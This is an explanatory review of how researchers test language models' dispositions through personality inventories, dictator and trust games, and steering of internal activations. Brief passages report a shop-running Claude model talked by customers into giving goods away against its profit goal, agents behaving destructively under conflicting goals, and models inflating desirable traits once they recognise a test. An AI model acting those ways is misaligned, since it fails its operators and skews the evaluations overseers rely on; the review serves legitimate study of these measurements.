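# Behavioural tests of generosity, personality and everyday choice in language models

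## What does it mean to test a language model's dispositions?

Behavioural tests of language models are questionnaires, games and dilemmas that researchers give to the model behind a chatbot to learn what it tends to do. Most of them began as tests of people. The questionnaires come from psychometrics, which Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, define as the science of developing and validating standardised tests of psychological attributes. The money-sharing games and lotteries come from experimental economics. A large literature now uses both to describe models as agreeable, cautious, generous or impulsive. These descriptions matter to people who rely on a model's advice or assess its safety, and to social scientists who would like it to answer surveys in place of human volunteers. It is much less settled whether the descriptions are true.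 Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 29 scales and tasks to 56 models and concluded that the resulting profiles were largely produced by the way the models were measured.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. A sampling program then draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Suppose a question allows only "A" (keep the money) or "B" (share it), and the model gives B a probability of 70% at temperature 1, which is odds of 7 to 3. Changing the temperature to T raises those odds to the power 1/T, so at 0.5 they become 49 to 9 and B comes up 84% of the time. At temperature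 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which here is B.

Two researchers can ask the same model the same question at different temperatures and accurately report different results, one that it always shares and the other that it shares seven times in ten. Studies differ in the temperature they use. Meyer and colleagues worked at temperature 0, while Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, drew 20 answers to each question at temperature 1. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that temperature 0 gives near-perfect repeatability under conditions that may be the least like ordinary use.

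How a model responds to a test also depends on its training. Pre-training produces a network that continues text, so it may well follow a questionnaire item with another item instead of an answer. Post-training turns the network into an assistant that answers. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts the model towards answers that human annotators prefer. Lin notes that this can make the model tend to agree and to give answers that make it look good (social desirability bias). Meyer and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results provide little evidence about how networks behave before post-training.

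Finally, whoever deploys a model can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation. It may contain a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with given traits, values or circumstances. A model may have a system prompt even when the tester adds no instructions. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, accessed 24 models through a commercial service that applied each provider's default system prompt, and cautions that other prompts might have produced different behaviour.

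### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many similar situations. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the word "propensity" for much the same thing and contrast it with capability. More capability does not hurt performance, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. They imagine a system that favours red objects and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Researchers can therefore measure how strong the preference is by varying the amounts over a series of choices, but not from a single choice.

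A single answer is therefore weak evidence, and sometimes none. Lin recounts that Takemoto reported in 2024 that GPT models, faced with moral dilemmas, preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. Oh and Demberg then relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", without changing the lives at stake, and many of the preferences reversed. Meyer and colleagues hold that a profile describes a model only to the extent that it reappears when the items, the framing or the task change.

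A disposition also differs from knowledge of what is good. Andric had the 24 models sort 32 words, including "generous" and "greedy", under "self-interest" or "other-interest". The score adds the share of positive words filed under other-interest to the share of negative words filed under self-interest, then subtracts 1, so it runs from −1 to +1. The average was 0.87. Andric calls this an Implicit Association Test, after the human test that times people's reactions, but concedes that without reaction times it measures explicit associations between words. This is close to testing whether a model knows what the words mean. The scores correlated only weakly (0.22) with the share of generous choices the same models made elsewhere in the study, but with 24 models the confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.57, so a moderate relation remains possible.

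In this literature, calling a model generous describes its output and makes no claim about its feelings. Taubenfeld and colleagues, who study traits including empathy and impulsiveness, say in a footnote that their work does not address sentience, and Andric likewise sets aside conscious belief. Lin thinks the difference between people and models also affects what their test answers mean. When a person agrees with "I worry about the future", the answer presupposes a lasting self and some stake in what happens to it. Nobody has established either for current models, so we cannot assume that the same answer from a model means the same thing.

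### Generosity, asked in four ways

The simplest way to test a model's dispositions is to have it rate itself. A self-report inventory is a questionnaire in which the respondent rates statements about itself, and each statement with its numbered scale is called a Likert item. Andric wrote 15 Likert items about altruistic attitudes, everyday helpfulness and self-sacrifice, each rated from 1 to 7. The average rating across the 24 models was 5.65, which is 77.5% of the way up the scale.

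Researchers can also offer a model money. In the dictator game, a player receives a sum and decides how much of it to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 imaginary units to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. With no persona, it passed on 46.4% on average. People give about 28%, according to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite. Andric used a version in which the only options were to keep all of $10 or to split it evenly. This is a forced choice, a question that allows only the listed options, usually two, with no way to be neutral or decline. It cannot record that a model would have given $2.

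A third approach examines the advice a model gives. In a format known as the situational judgement test, Taubenfeld and colleagues describe a dilemma as a user might, let the model reply in its own words, and have a second model sort the reply under one of two courses of action. In one of their examples, a user could help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. If the model recommends helping, it is unclear whether that is generous, because the user is the one who loses sleep. Taubenfeld and colleagues raise the case because a model that "puts itself in another's shoes" could take the friend's perspective or the user's, and the two lead to opposite advice. They rewrote their questionnaire statements to remove the ambiguity.

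The last way is to let the model give away something real. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one of them to run a small shop in its office. Willison noted in *Project Vend* (2025) that the model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that its system prompt made it the owner of a vending machine, tasked with making a profit. Customers persuaded it over a messaging service to give them many discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up from December, adds that mischievous employees goaded the shopkeeper into selling at a substantial loss.

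The shopkeeper gave away a lot, but it had been told to make money, and it gave the goods away largely because people kept pressing. Its gifts could therefore reflect compliance or incompetence at running a shop rather than generosity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to tests that mix up tendency and ability in this way. They also object to "what would you do" questions because the answers have no consequences. The shop test avoids the second problem but still has the first, so replacing questionnaires with real actions does not by itself separate tendency from ability.

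Economists would call the self-rating a stated preference, which is what a respondent says it values when asked in general terms. The split, the advice and the discounts are choices from which the researcher infers revealed preferences, although only the shopkeeper's choices were carried out.

The four tests are unlikely to all agree, partly because they differ in who loses out when the model is generous. Nobody does in the questionnaire, while in the other three tests it is an imaginary player, the user and a real business, respectively. A self-rating can be high because the model tends to produce high numbers. An even split in the dictator game can come from the many descriptions of that game in the training text, and the shop prompt named a goal that conflicts with giving. The software around a model may also affect the results. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports tests of 14 models inside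 four agent harnesses, which are programs that let a model use tools and carry out tasks. It argues that the values an agent displays can differ from those of the model inside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model does well on a dilemma benchmark and then behaves destructively as an agent with conflicting goals. Two measures of generosity can therefore disagree without either being faulty, because they may be measuring different things.

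### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a score, and Lin divides it into three forms. Test-retest reliability is stability over time: a model that passes on 46 units today passes on about 46 next week. Parallel-forms reliability is stability under rewording, which failed when "(A)" replaced "Case 1". Internal consistency is agreement among items, so that a model that endorses "I like to share" also rejects "I keep things for myself". A score's correlation with any outside measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With a modest reliability of 0.40, the highest observable correlation is about 0.63, however close the true relation. A provider can also update a model without notice, and Lin points out that evidence of reliability in one version does not cover the next.

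A personality test can give a reliable score without measuring a trait. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for all 300 personality items, regardless of content. The other models showed a milder form of this problem. On scales where almost all items were worded in the same direction, Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On scales with equal numbers of items worded in opposite directions, consistency fell to about zero. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) states the textbook rule that high reliability is necessary for high validity but not sufficient.

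Construct validity is the accumulated evidence that a score means what its users think it means. A generosity score lacks construct validity if it rises because the model favours whichever option is labelled "B". Lin cites a stricter condition from Borsboom and colleagues, who hold that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score.

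Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing that condition than most, because they could alter their model's internal activity. They found internal features that differed between generous and selfish prompts, then used that difference to push the model's activity in either direction without giving it a persona. Sharing changed as expected, and so did behaviour in a trust game. As the investor, the model put in 16.4% of its money without a push, 43.2% when pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when pushed the other way. Its answers to reasoning puzzles barely changed. This is good evidence that something inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct drives choices across several games. It is less clear what to call it, because the features came from instructions to act generously or selfishly, and may have as much to do with playing a part as with any tendency the model has by default.

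Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts behaviour measured in some other way. A generosity questionnaire has predictive validity if the models that score highest on it also give away the most when they control a budget. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that their estimates of a propensity from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. However, they had first pushed the models towards one end of the propensity or the other, and a tendency induced this way is presumably easier to track than the smaller differences between models left alone.

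### Measuring a model and simulating people

Researchers run these tests either to measure a model's own defaults or to simulate people, and the two purposes are easy to confuse because the prompts can look identical. A model's defaults are how it behaves when it isn't given a persona. Meyer and colleagues choose to measure these, arguing that default behaviour matters most to a deployed model's actual use, though they admit that what counts as an individual model remains an open question. For simulation, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as "virtual subjects" that generate the answers a study would otherwise collect from participants, with persona prompts to match each subject to a type of user.

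In the dictator game, a model's default behaviour can differ widely from behaviour that resembles the average human player's. Zhang and colleagues changed only one persona word in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away 49.1% when told to be generous, barely more than its default of 46.4%, and 22.1% when told to be selfish. The human average is 28%, so the selfish persona imitates the average player better than the default does. That match doesn't show how the model behaves without a persona. The 46.4% figure does, and its distance from the human average is not a fault in the measurement.

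Differences between models partly persist when the models are given personas. *EigenBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores models on values by having them judge one another's answers, combined five models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1, with five persona settings ("utilitarian", "taoist", "empathetic", "corporate" and neutral). The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores and the model for 21%, which the paper interprets as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts. That interpretation is reasonable, but the split depends on the personas chosen, and a milder set would probably have increased the models' share.

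Evidence that a model has stable tendencies of its own does not show that it can simulate people, or the reverse. A model could have stable defaults that resemble no human population. It could also reproduce survey results precisely by following personas while having no settled tendency of its own. Lin therefore sets further requirements for simulation: the model's answers must match the spread of human responses or the effects found in human experiments, and they must still match when the wording changes. Because 1,000 answers from one model are repeated draws from a single source, a researcher who counts them as 1,000 participants will report far more certainty than the data support.

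Researchers disagree about whether language models can simulate human participants. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) advises psychologists not to use models as participants, though it accepts them for brainstorming and pilot tests. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, are more hopeful about simulation under certain conditions. They distrust attempts to make simulated answers interchangeable with human ones through better prompts or further training. They favour statistical calibration, which uses some real human data to correct for the model's errors. Under explicit assumptions, this can estimate an effect more precisely and at lower cost than a study with human participants alone.

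## What happens when a model takes a human personality test?

Researchers who give a language model a personality test usually choose one that measures the Big Five, five traits that psychologists use to describe how people differ. Extraversion runs from quiet to outgoing, agreeableness from cold to kind and generous, conscientiousness from careless to organised, neuroticism from calm to anxious, and openness from conventional to curious. Psychologists derived these traits from language. People rated one another using adjectives for personality traits, and the ratings fell into about five clusters. This is a reason to expect a network trained on text to handle the tests well, whether or not it has anything like a personality.

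### From answers to a score

The questionnaires consist of Likert items such as "I love to help others", usually with answers from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Many studies take their items from the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection that comes in versions of 50, 100, 120 and 300 items. Some items, called reverse-keyed, describe the low end of a trait. The scorer subtracts the answers to these items from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1 and a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all the answers for a trait to get its score.

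Suppose an agreeableness scale has two items, "I am caring" and "I am cold", and the second is reverse-keyed, so an answer of 5 counts as 1 and an answer of 1 counts as 5. A model that answers 5 to both items scores (5 + 1)/2 = 3. A model that answers 3 to both, or 1 to both, also scores 3.

The reversed item counters acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Without it, the first model would have scored a perfect 5 for agreeableness. Balanced keying, which means using as many reversed items as ordinary ones, brings that score back to the midpoint. But a model that contradicted itself then gets the same average as one that chose the neutral answer twice. The spread of the converted answers distinguishes them, with a standard deviation of 2 for the first model and 0 for the second.

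*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) measures acquiescence directly, by taking the average converted answer on ordinary items and subtracting the average on reversed items. The model that answered 5 twice gets 5 − 1 = 4, the maximum, and the neutral model gets 0. On a 50-item inventory, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. The average among roughly a million people who had taken the same test online was close to zero. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of those people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The other two models were well outside the usual human range. A model with a value of 1.5 would score three quarters of a point higher on every trait on a test with only ordinary items than on a balanced test.

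### The first profiles

The Machine Personality Inventory was an early attempt to turn these questionnaires into a standard test for models. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, rewrote items from the public pool in the second person ("You love to help others") and offered five lettered options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". They gave the 120-item version to six models and compared the results with those of 619,150 people. They reported the standard deviation for each trait along with the mean, because a respondent with a stable trait should answer all the items about it similarly.

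The results for BART, a small model without post-training, show why that was sensible. Its openness score was 3.00, not far from the human average of 3.44, but its standard deviation was 2.00. On a scale from 1 to 5, this combination is possible only if half the converted answers were 5 and half were 1. Choosing "Very Accurate" every time would produce this result if the test had equal numbers of ordinary and reversed openness items. BART also scored 4.00 for extraversion, with a standard deviation of 1.73, which implies three quarters 5s and one quarter 1s. If it was picking the same option throughout, its high extraversion score only reflects a scale with more ordinary items than reversed ones.

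Jiang and colleagues concluded that two of the post-trained models, Alpaca 7B and GPT-3.5, were as consistent as people on all five traits. Their figures support this only for Alpaca, whose standard deviations ran from 0.87 to 1.08, compared with 0.99 to 1.06 for people. GPT-3.5's ran from 1.22 to 1.76, making it about as inconsistent as the models they describe as lacking stable personalities.

The study also introduced Personality Prompting, a way of changing the scores. The researcher picks a trait and a few adjectives for it, the model writes a short portrait of a person with those qualities, and the researcher adds the portrait to the prompt as a persona. GPT-3.5's agreeableness rose from 3.58 to 5.00, with the model answering every item at the extreme. Neuroticism was harder to induce and rose only from 3.12 to 3.75. The personas also affected the model's short essays about imagined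 situations. People who compared these with the unprompted model's essays usually noticed the intended change, but they noticed low conscientiousness only 45% of the time, no better than guessing.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) later ran a much larger validation in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. Testing reliability and validity takes many respondents, and a model with a fixed prompt is only one. They therefore created 1,250 artificial respondents for each model by combining 50 short biographies ("My favorite holiday is Halloween"), five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. Each respondent took a 300-item inventory, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 questionnaires on related matters such as aggression and creativity. The researchers presented each item on its own and recorded the option to which the model gave the highest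 probability, instead of having it write an answer.

Post-training made the clearest difference among the 18 models. When Serapio-García and colleagues correlated each trait's score on one inventory with its score on the other, the average correlation was 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. It was 0.00 for Llama 2 70B, which had no post-training. Larger post-trained models generally did better than smaller ones, and their scores tended to correlate with the other questionnaires as human scores do. For example, more agreeable respondents reported less aggression.

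Serapio-García and colleagues then set the level of each trait by prompt, using 104 adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to define nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the scores closely followed the requested order, with rank correlations averaging 0.80 or more. But the size of the change between the lowest and highest settings differed widely, from an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 for Flan-PaLM 540B to 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Setting all five traits at once was harder, particularly for small models. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt addressed only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it addressed all five.

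The most interesting result is that inventory scores correlated with how the models wrote outside the questionnaire. The largest model in each of four families wrote social media posts under the same 2,250 trait-setting prompts, and a separate program estimated personality from the posts. Inventory scores correlated with these estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Serapio-García and colleagues take this as evidence that the inventory captures latent personality. A weaker reading seems safer, because an instruction to be "extremely talkative" raises the extraversion score and makes the posts chattier, so the two will correlate even in a model with no tendencies of its own. The prompts also pushed traits to extremes that are rare among people, and a wider spread of scores produces a higher correlation. The result shows that a prompted persona carries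 over to a different task, but it leaves open whether a score obtained without a persona predicts the model's writing.

Around the same time, Perez and colleagues replaced the psychologists' items with statements written by a language model, to which the tested model answers yes or no. These model-written evaluations make it easy to test for almost any trait. Blas and colleagues adapted the method in 2026. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct speak as a person with a trait or without it ("neurotic" or "not neurotic"), generated 35,000 short texts for each and kept 500 that were fluent and not near-copies of one another. They then represented the texts as vectors and compared the averages, which showed that their sets were 86% to 94% similar to those of Perez and colleagues. The two batches of machine-written statements therefore have similar content, but this can't show that either measures neuroticism,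 because the content depends on the generating model's idea of a neurotic person. Psychologists choose inventory items partly by checking how people answer them.

### The same test five days later

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, checked test-retest reliability by giving seven models the same questionnaires twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the other six models in June 2024. To get answers, they told the models "Pretend you are a human", and where that failed they added "Please, pretend just for the sake of the game". The results therefore describe the kind of person a model plays when nobody specifies one, which may not match its tendencies as an assistant.

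Stability varied widely between models. Of 21 scales, 17 reached at least fair agreement between the two sessions for Llama 3, 16 for GPT-4o and 14 for GPT-3.5, but only six for GPT-4 and five for Gemini. GPT-4's conscientiousness score is another case of an average hiding changes in individual answers. Its answers to the individual items agreed between sessions less often than chance would predict, but the changes cancelled out, so it scored 3.67 both times.

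Low agreement coefficients can also mislead. On a four-item altruism scale, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 3 all had coefficients of about zero. Yet their means imply that their scores barely changed, with each model answering 5 to all four items in one session and giving three 5s and one 4 in the other. The coefficients measure whether the same items score high and low both times, so they are unreliable when almost every answer is the same.

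All seven models averaged between 4.50 and 5.00 on altruism, compared with 3.97 for people. On the scales that Bodroža and colleagues considered stable enough to interpret, most scores were within one standard deviation of the human mean, and most of the exceptions made the models look good. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral were unusually agreeable, and four of the seven models scored low on Machiavellianism, a trait that combines manipulativeness and cynicism. Mixtral, however, had the maximum score for altruism and an above-average score for Machiavellianism. That combination would be puzzling in a person, which gives some reason to doubt that the two scales measure the same traits in Mixtral as they do in people.

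### Do the five traits hold together in models?

Averaging a dozen extraversion items into one score makes sense for people because their answers to those items tend to correlate. People who agree that they are talkative also tend to agree that they are energetic, but these answers are much less useful for predicting how tidy they are. Factor analysis uses the correlations between answers to find such groups of items. If a model's answers don't group in this way, its "extraversion" score is an average of items that may not measure the same trait.

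Sühr and colleagues looked for the five groups in answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B Chat. They had each model answer the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the Big Five Inventory, as 100 different personas. None of the models produced the five clean groups that appear in human data. On a standard measure of how well the five-trait model fits, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is acceptable, GPT-4 scored 0.58, GPT-3.5 scored 0.36 and Llama 2 scored 0.32 when the personas answered all items in one conversation. The strict five-trait model fits people poorly too, since human answers score only 0.71 on a comparable test. Human data reach or approach acceptable levels once the analysis allows for three sub-traits within each trait and a general tendency to agree. With those additions, the calculation for the language models never reached a solution.

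Cronbach's alpha did not reveal the poor fit. It was 0.94 for Llama 2, which had the worst fit of the three models. Sühr and colleagues point out that alpha assumes the items reflect a single trait, so a high value can't establish that they do.

Serapio-García and colleagues based their case on agreement between inventories and on links to other questionnaires, not on factor structure, and the best models did well by those standards. Sühr and colleagues also acknowledge that a 300-item inventory might fit better than a 60-item one, or that the PaLM models might be better at simulating a varied population. But some of the evidence from Serapio-García and colleagues supports Sühr and colleagues' criticism, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on different traits tended to rise and fall together. Its scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at 0.84, but this was only 0.28 higher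 than the typical correlation between different traits, short of the 0.40 gap that Serapio-García and colleagues required.

When Jiang and colleagues used Personality Prompting to make GPT-3.5 more open, its agreeableness also rose from 3.58 to 4.25 and its neuroticism fell from 3.12 to 2.12. Prompting for extraversion raised conscientiousness from 3.83 to 4.54. Asking for one good quality seems to have strengthened others, as if the model had a general idea of an admirable person as well as ideas of the separate traits. But the model wrote the personality descriptions used in the prompts, so these may simply have mentioned several virtues at once.

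It is still unclear whether human personality inventories are valid for language models, even newer ones. Meyer and colleagues found near-zero consistency on balanced scales. Blas and colleagues changed one trait at a time in 13 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families and measured how the other four changed. Conscientious people also tend to be agreeable and calm, and extraverted people tend to be open. The models' traits moved together in the expected way in 46% of cases, and no model showed all four of the expected relations. Conscientiousness rose and fell with agreeableness in ten of the models, but it had the expected relation to neuroticism in only one.

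Sühr and colleagues also tried to run their analysis without personas but couldn't, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at temperature 1. The Big Five describe differences between respondents, and one model answering as itself provides no differences to analyse. Even a perfect five-trait structure among its personas would therefore describe the people the model can imitate, not its defaults.

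### Have the models seen the questions before?

The inventories are on the public web, along with their scoring keys and a great deal of writing about what the scores mean. Contamination would work differently here than in a mathematics benchmark, where memorised answers inflate the score, because personality items have no correct answers to memorise. A model might have learned that "I am cold" counts against agreeableness, or what a well-adjusted respondent typically says. It could then produce a consistent profile just from knowing the questionnaire, and that consistency would raise its reliability statistics.

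Rewording the items is one way to check whether a model's answers depend on recalling the exact sentences. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, paraphrased a 100-item inventory by hand and found that the models distorted their answers about as much as they had on the original. The distortion therefore probably doesn't depend on exact recall. Familiarity with this kind of questionnaire could still play a part, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and the format. Salecha and colleagues suspect that popularity matters, and that the same distortion may not appear for traits that training text covers less.

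Bodroža and colleagues found that most of their models were more stable on the BFI-2 than on the HEXACO-100, an inventory of six traits. They suggest that the HEXACO-100 requires more improvisation because it asks about specific experiences, such as cleaning one's office. Another explanation is that the models may have seen more discussion of the Big Five. Newly written items about equally ordinary experiences would help to separate the two explanations. Model-written items avoid the published wording, but they are only a partial remedy because a model trained on descriptions of the Big Five will reproduce those descriptions in the items it writes.

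### Looking good when the test is obvious

People taking a survey tend to claim desirable qualities and deny undesirable ones. Psychologists have scales for detecting this, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to models by asking whether statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" are true of them. Few people could honestly say "always", so someone who claims many such virtues is probably trying to look good. The inference is weaker for a chatbot, because it may well admit a mistake whenever a user alleges one.

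Salecha and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. They gave models the same 100 items in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. A prompt with 20 items is plainly a personality test, while a prompt with one item is just a statement to rate. If the answers reflected only the content of the items, the batch size shouldn't affect them much. GPT-4's scores changed as follows.

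| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every trait moved in the direction people regard as desirable. A shift of 1.2 standard deviations would take a person from the middle of the population to roughly the top eighth. From one item to ten, the average shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

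Models may change their answers in a long prompt because they recognise the test, or because of something else about the prompt. Salecha and colleagues gave models five items and asked where the questions came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers to single-item prompts then shifted about as much as when it was given five items at once. This is the best evidence for recognition, because the prompt stayed short and only the information changed. But recognition can't fully explain the shift, because Claude 3 identified the survey as reliably as GPT-4, while the answers of Claude 3 Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models tested, shifted by only 0.29 standard deviations.

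Acquiescence explains at most part of the shift. A growing tendency to agree would not easily explain why neuroticism fell while the other four traits rose. When Salecha and colleagues reworded every item as its negation, GPT-4's shift dropped to 0.54 standard deviations, less than half of the original, but a sizeable pull towards desirable answers remained. When they worded every item positively, the shift stayed at 1.15. Changing the order of the items and varying the temperature from 0 to 1.2 made little difference.

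Bodroža and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. Their battery included a scale that measures how much respondents exaggerate their warmth and dutifulness, and apart from Llama 3 the models scored mostly in the normal human range. They conclude that the models' high scores on prosocial traits can be considered true. That conclusion relies heavily on one questionnaire to validate another, even though the models were playing a human while they answered both. The batch-size experiment is more convincing because it doesn't depend on taking any answer at face value.

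The effect is large enough to make older profiles hard to compare. Serapio-García and colleagues presented items singly, which should limit the distortion, while Sühr and colleagues tried both single items and whole questionnaires. One researcher could report that GPT-4 is about as agreeable as the average person and another that it is far more agreeable, and both could be right about the version of the test they used. The shifts were larger in the newer and bigger models of 2023 and early 2024, but that trend is based on eight models and doesn't establish the size of the shift in models released since.

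A model can present itself well on a personality survey without wanting to impress anyone. People also tend to present themselves well on these surveys, so a network that predicts plausible answers might reproduce the habit from human examples. Post-training could have the same effect, as Lin suggests. Salecha and colleagues leave it to later research to determine how much training data and preference tuning each contribute.

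### Changing the score from inside the model

A model prompted to be agreeable can imitate that description. Researchers can also change the internal activity that produces the model's answers, as Zhang and colleagues did for generosity. Blas and colleagues applied this approach to all five traits in 14 post-trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the result with the 120-item Machine Personality Inventory and with open questions about imagined situations.

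At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. For a given trait, Blas and colleagues had the model process 500 statements expressing it and 500 expressing its opposite, each as a reply to "Tell me about yourself". They averaged h over each group, subtracted one average from the other and halved the result to get a direction, v. During testing they replaced h with h + αv as the model answered. An α of 1 moves h by the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to either one. They raised α step by step until the text stopped being fluent, then picked the layer and α with the greatest effect.

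The method worked well on the open questions. It beat five other ways of deriving a direction in 89.5% of comparisons, its effects were strongest in the middle layers, and the expression of a trait rose roughly in proportion to α. It also outperformed Personality Prompting in 11 of the 14 models, by between 3.6% and 16.4%, whereas an earlier study had found prompting better. Combining the two did best in 13 models. GPT-5.1 rated the written answers for these comparisons.

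The inventory scores also moved, but much less regularly. The same method did best in only 47.3% of comparisons, even with ties counted as wins, and the scores followed no clear pattern across layers or settings. The inventory allowed a single letter as an answer, whereas the open questions drew up to 64 tokens of text, so the two formats may depend on different parts of the computation. The layer and strength that most changed what a model wrote were not reliably the ones that most changed how it rated itself, so a human inventory is a poor guide to how strongly one has steered a model's writing.

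The writing also doesn't always make clear exactly what the steering changes. Blas and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for an essay on the film *Finding Nemo* and added a direction for sadism partway through. The essay went on to describe Marlin, the anxious father fish, as a manipulator who delights in the suffering of others. The model was attributing cruelty to a character, which is different from being cruel to its reader or tending to act cruelly. Answers to the open questions are less ambiguous because the researchers made each one begin with "I would", but they still describe hypothetical conduct.

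## How do models share money and choose between charities?

In an economic game, a model makes a decision that affects another player, rather than describing itself as it would in a personality inventory. Economists devised these games to find out when people act against their own financial interest. The games suit language models because a few sentences explain the rules and the answer is usually a single number. But players can choose the same number for different reasons, and each game rules out only some of those reasons.

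### Four games

The recipient in a dictator game has no say, so a player who only wants money keeps all of it. A player who gives some away must have another motive. The player may value the recipient's gain for its own sake (altruism), dislike unequal outcomes, or just be doing what the experiment seems to call for. The basic game can't separate these motives because all of them favour giving.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of the money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both players get nothing. A proposer who offers $40 out of $100 may be fair-minded, or may fear that the responder would reject $10. Having the same player also play the dictator game helps distinguish these motives. A player who gives $10 as a dictator but offers $40 as a proposer is probably adding the other $30 to avoid rejection. A responder who only wanted money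 would accept $1, so one who turns down $20 is giving up money to avoid or punish an unfair split.

In the trust game, an investor sends some money to another player, the experimenter multiplies it, usually by three, and the other player decides how much to send back. If the money is tripled, the investor makes a profit when more than a third of the new total comes back, so sending money could be a gift or an investment. The amount sent back is better evidence of generosity because the other player gains nothing by returning it, though a sense of obligation could also explain it.

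In the public goods game, several players choose how much to pay into a shared account. Zhang and colleagues told their model that it had $20 and was playing with three others, and that every player would receive half of the total contributions. Each dollar paid in therefore returns 50 cents to the contributor and $2 to the group. If all four players pay in everything, each ends up with $40, but a player who pays nothing while the others pay in full gets $50. A player might contribute out of altruism or out of a willingness to match what it expects from the others, and a single round isn't enough to distinguish these motives.

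### Inequality aversion with 100 dollars

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 for players who dislike unequal outcomes. Suppose a dictator keeps s dollars out of 100, and s is at least 50. The recipient gets 100 − s, so the dictator is ahead by 2s − 100. The dictator's utility is

s − β(2s − 100),

where β measures how much each dollar of advantage bothers the dictator. Keeping one more dollar adds 1 to the first term and widens the gap by 2, so utility changes by 1 − 2β. The result depends on whether β is above or below 0.5.

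| Amount kept | Utility if β = 0.3 | Utility if β = 0.5 | Utility if β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| $75 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| $50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A dictator with β below 0.5 keeps everything, and one with β above 0.5 splits the money evenly. At exactly 0.5, keeping any amount from $50 to $100 is equally good. Keeping less than half is never attractive, because the dictator would lose money and also end up with less than the recipient, and the full theory has a separate penalty for having less.

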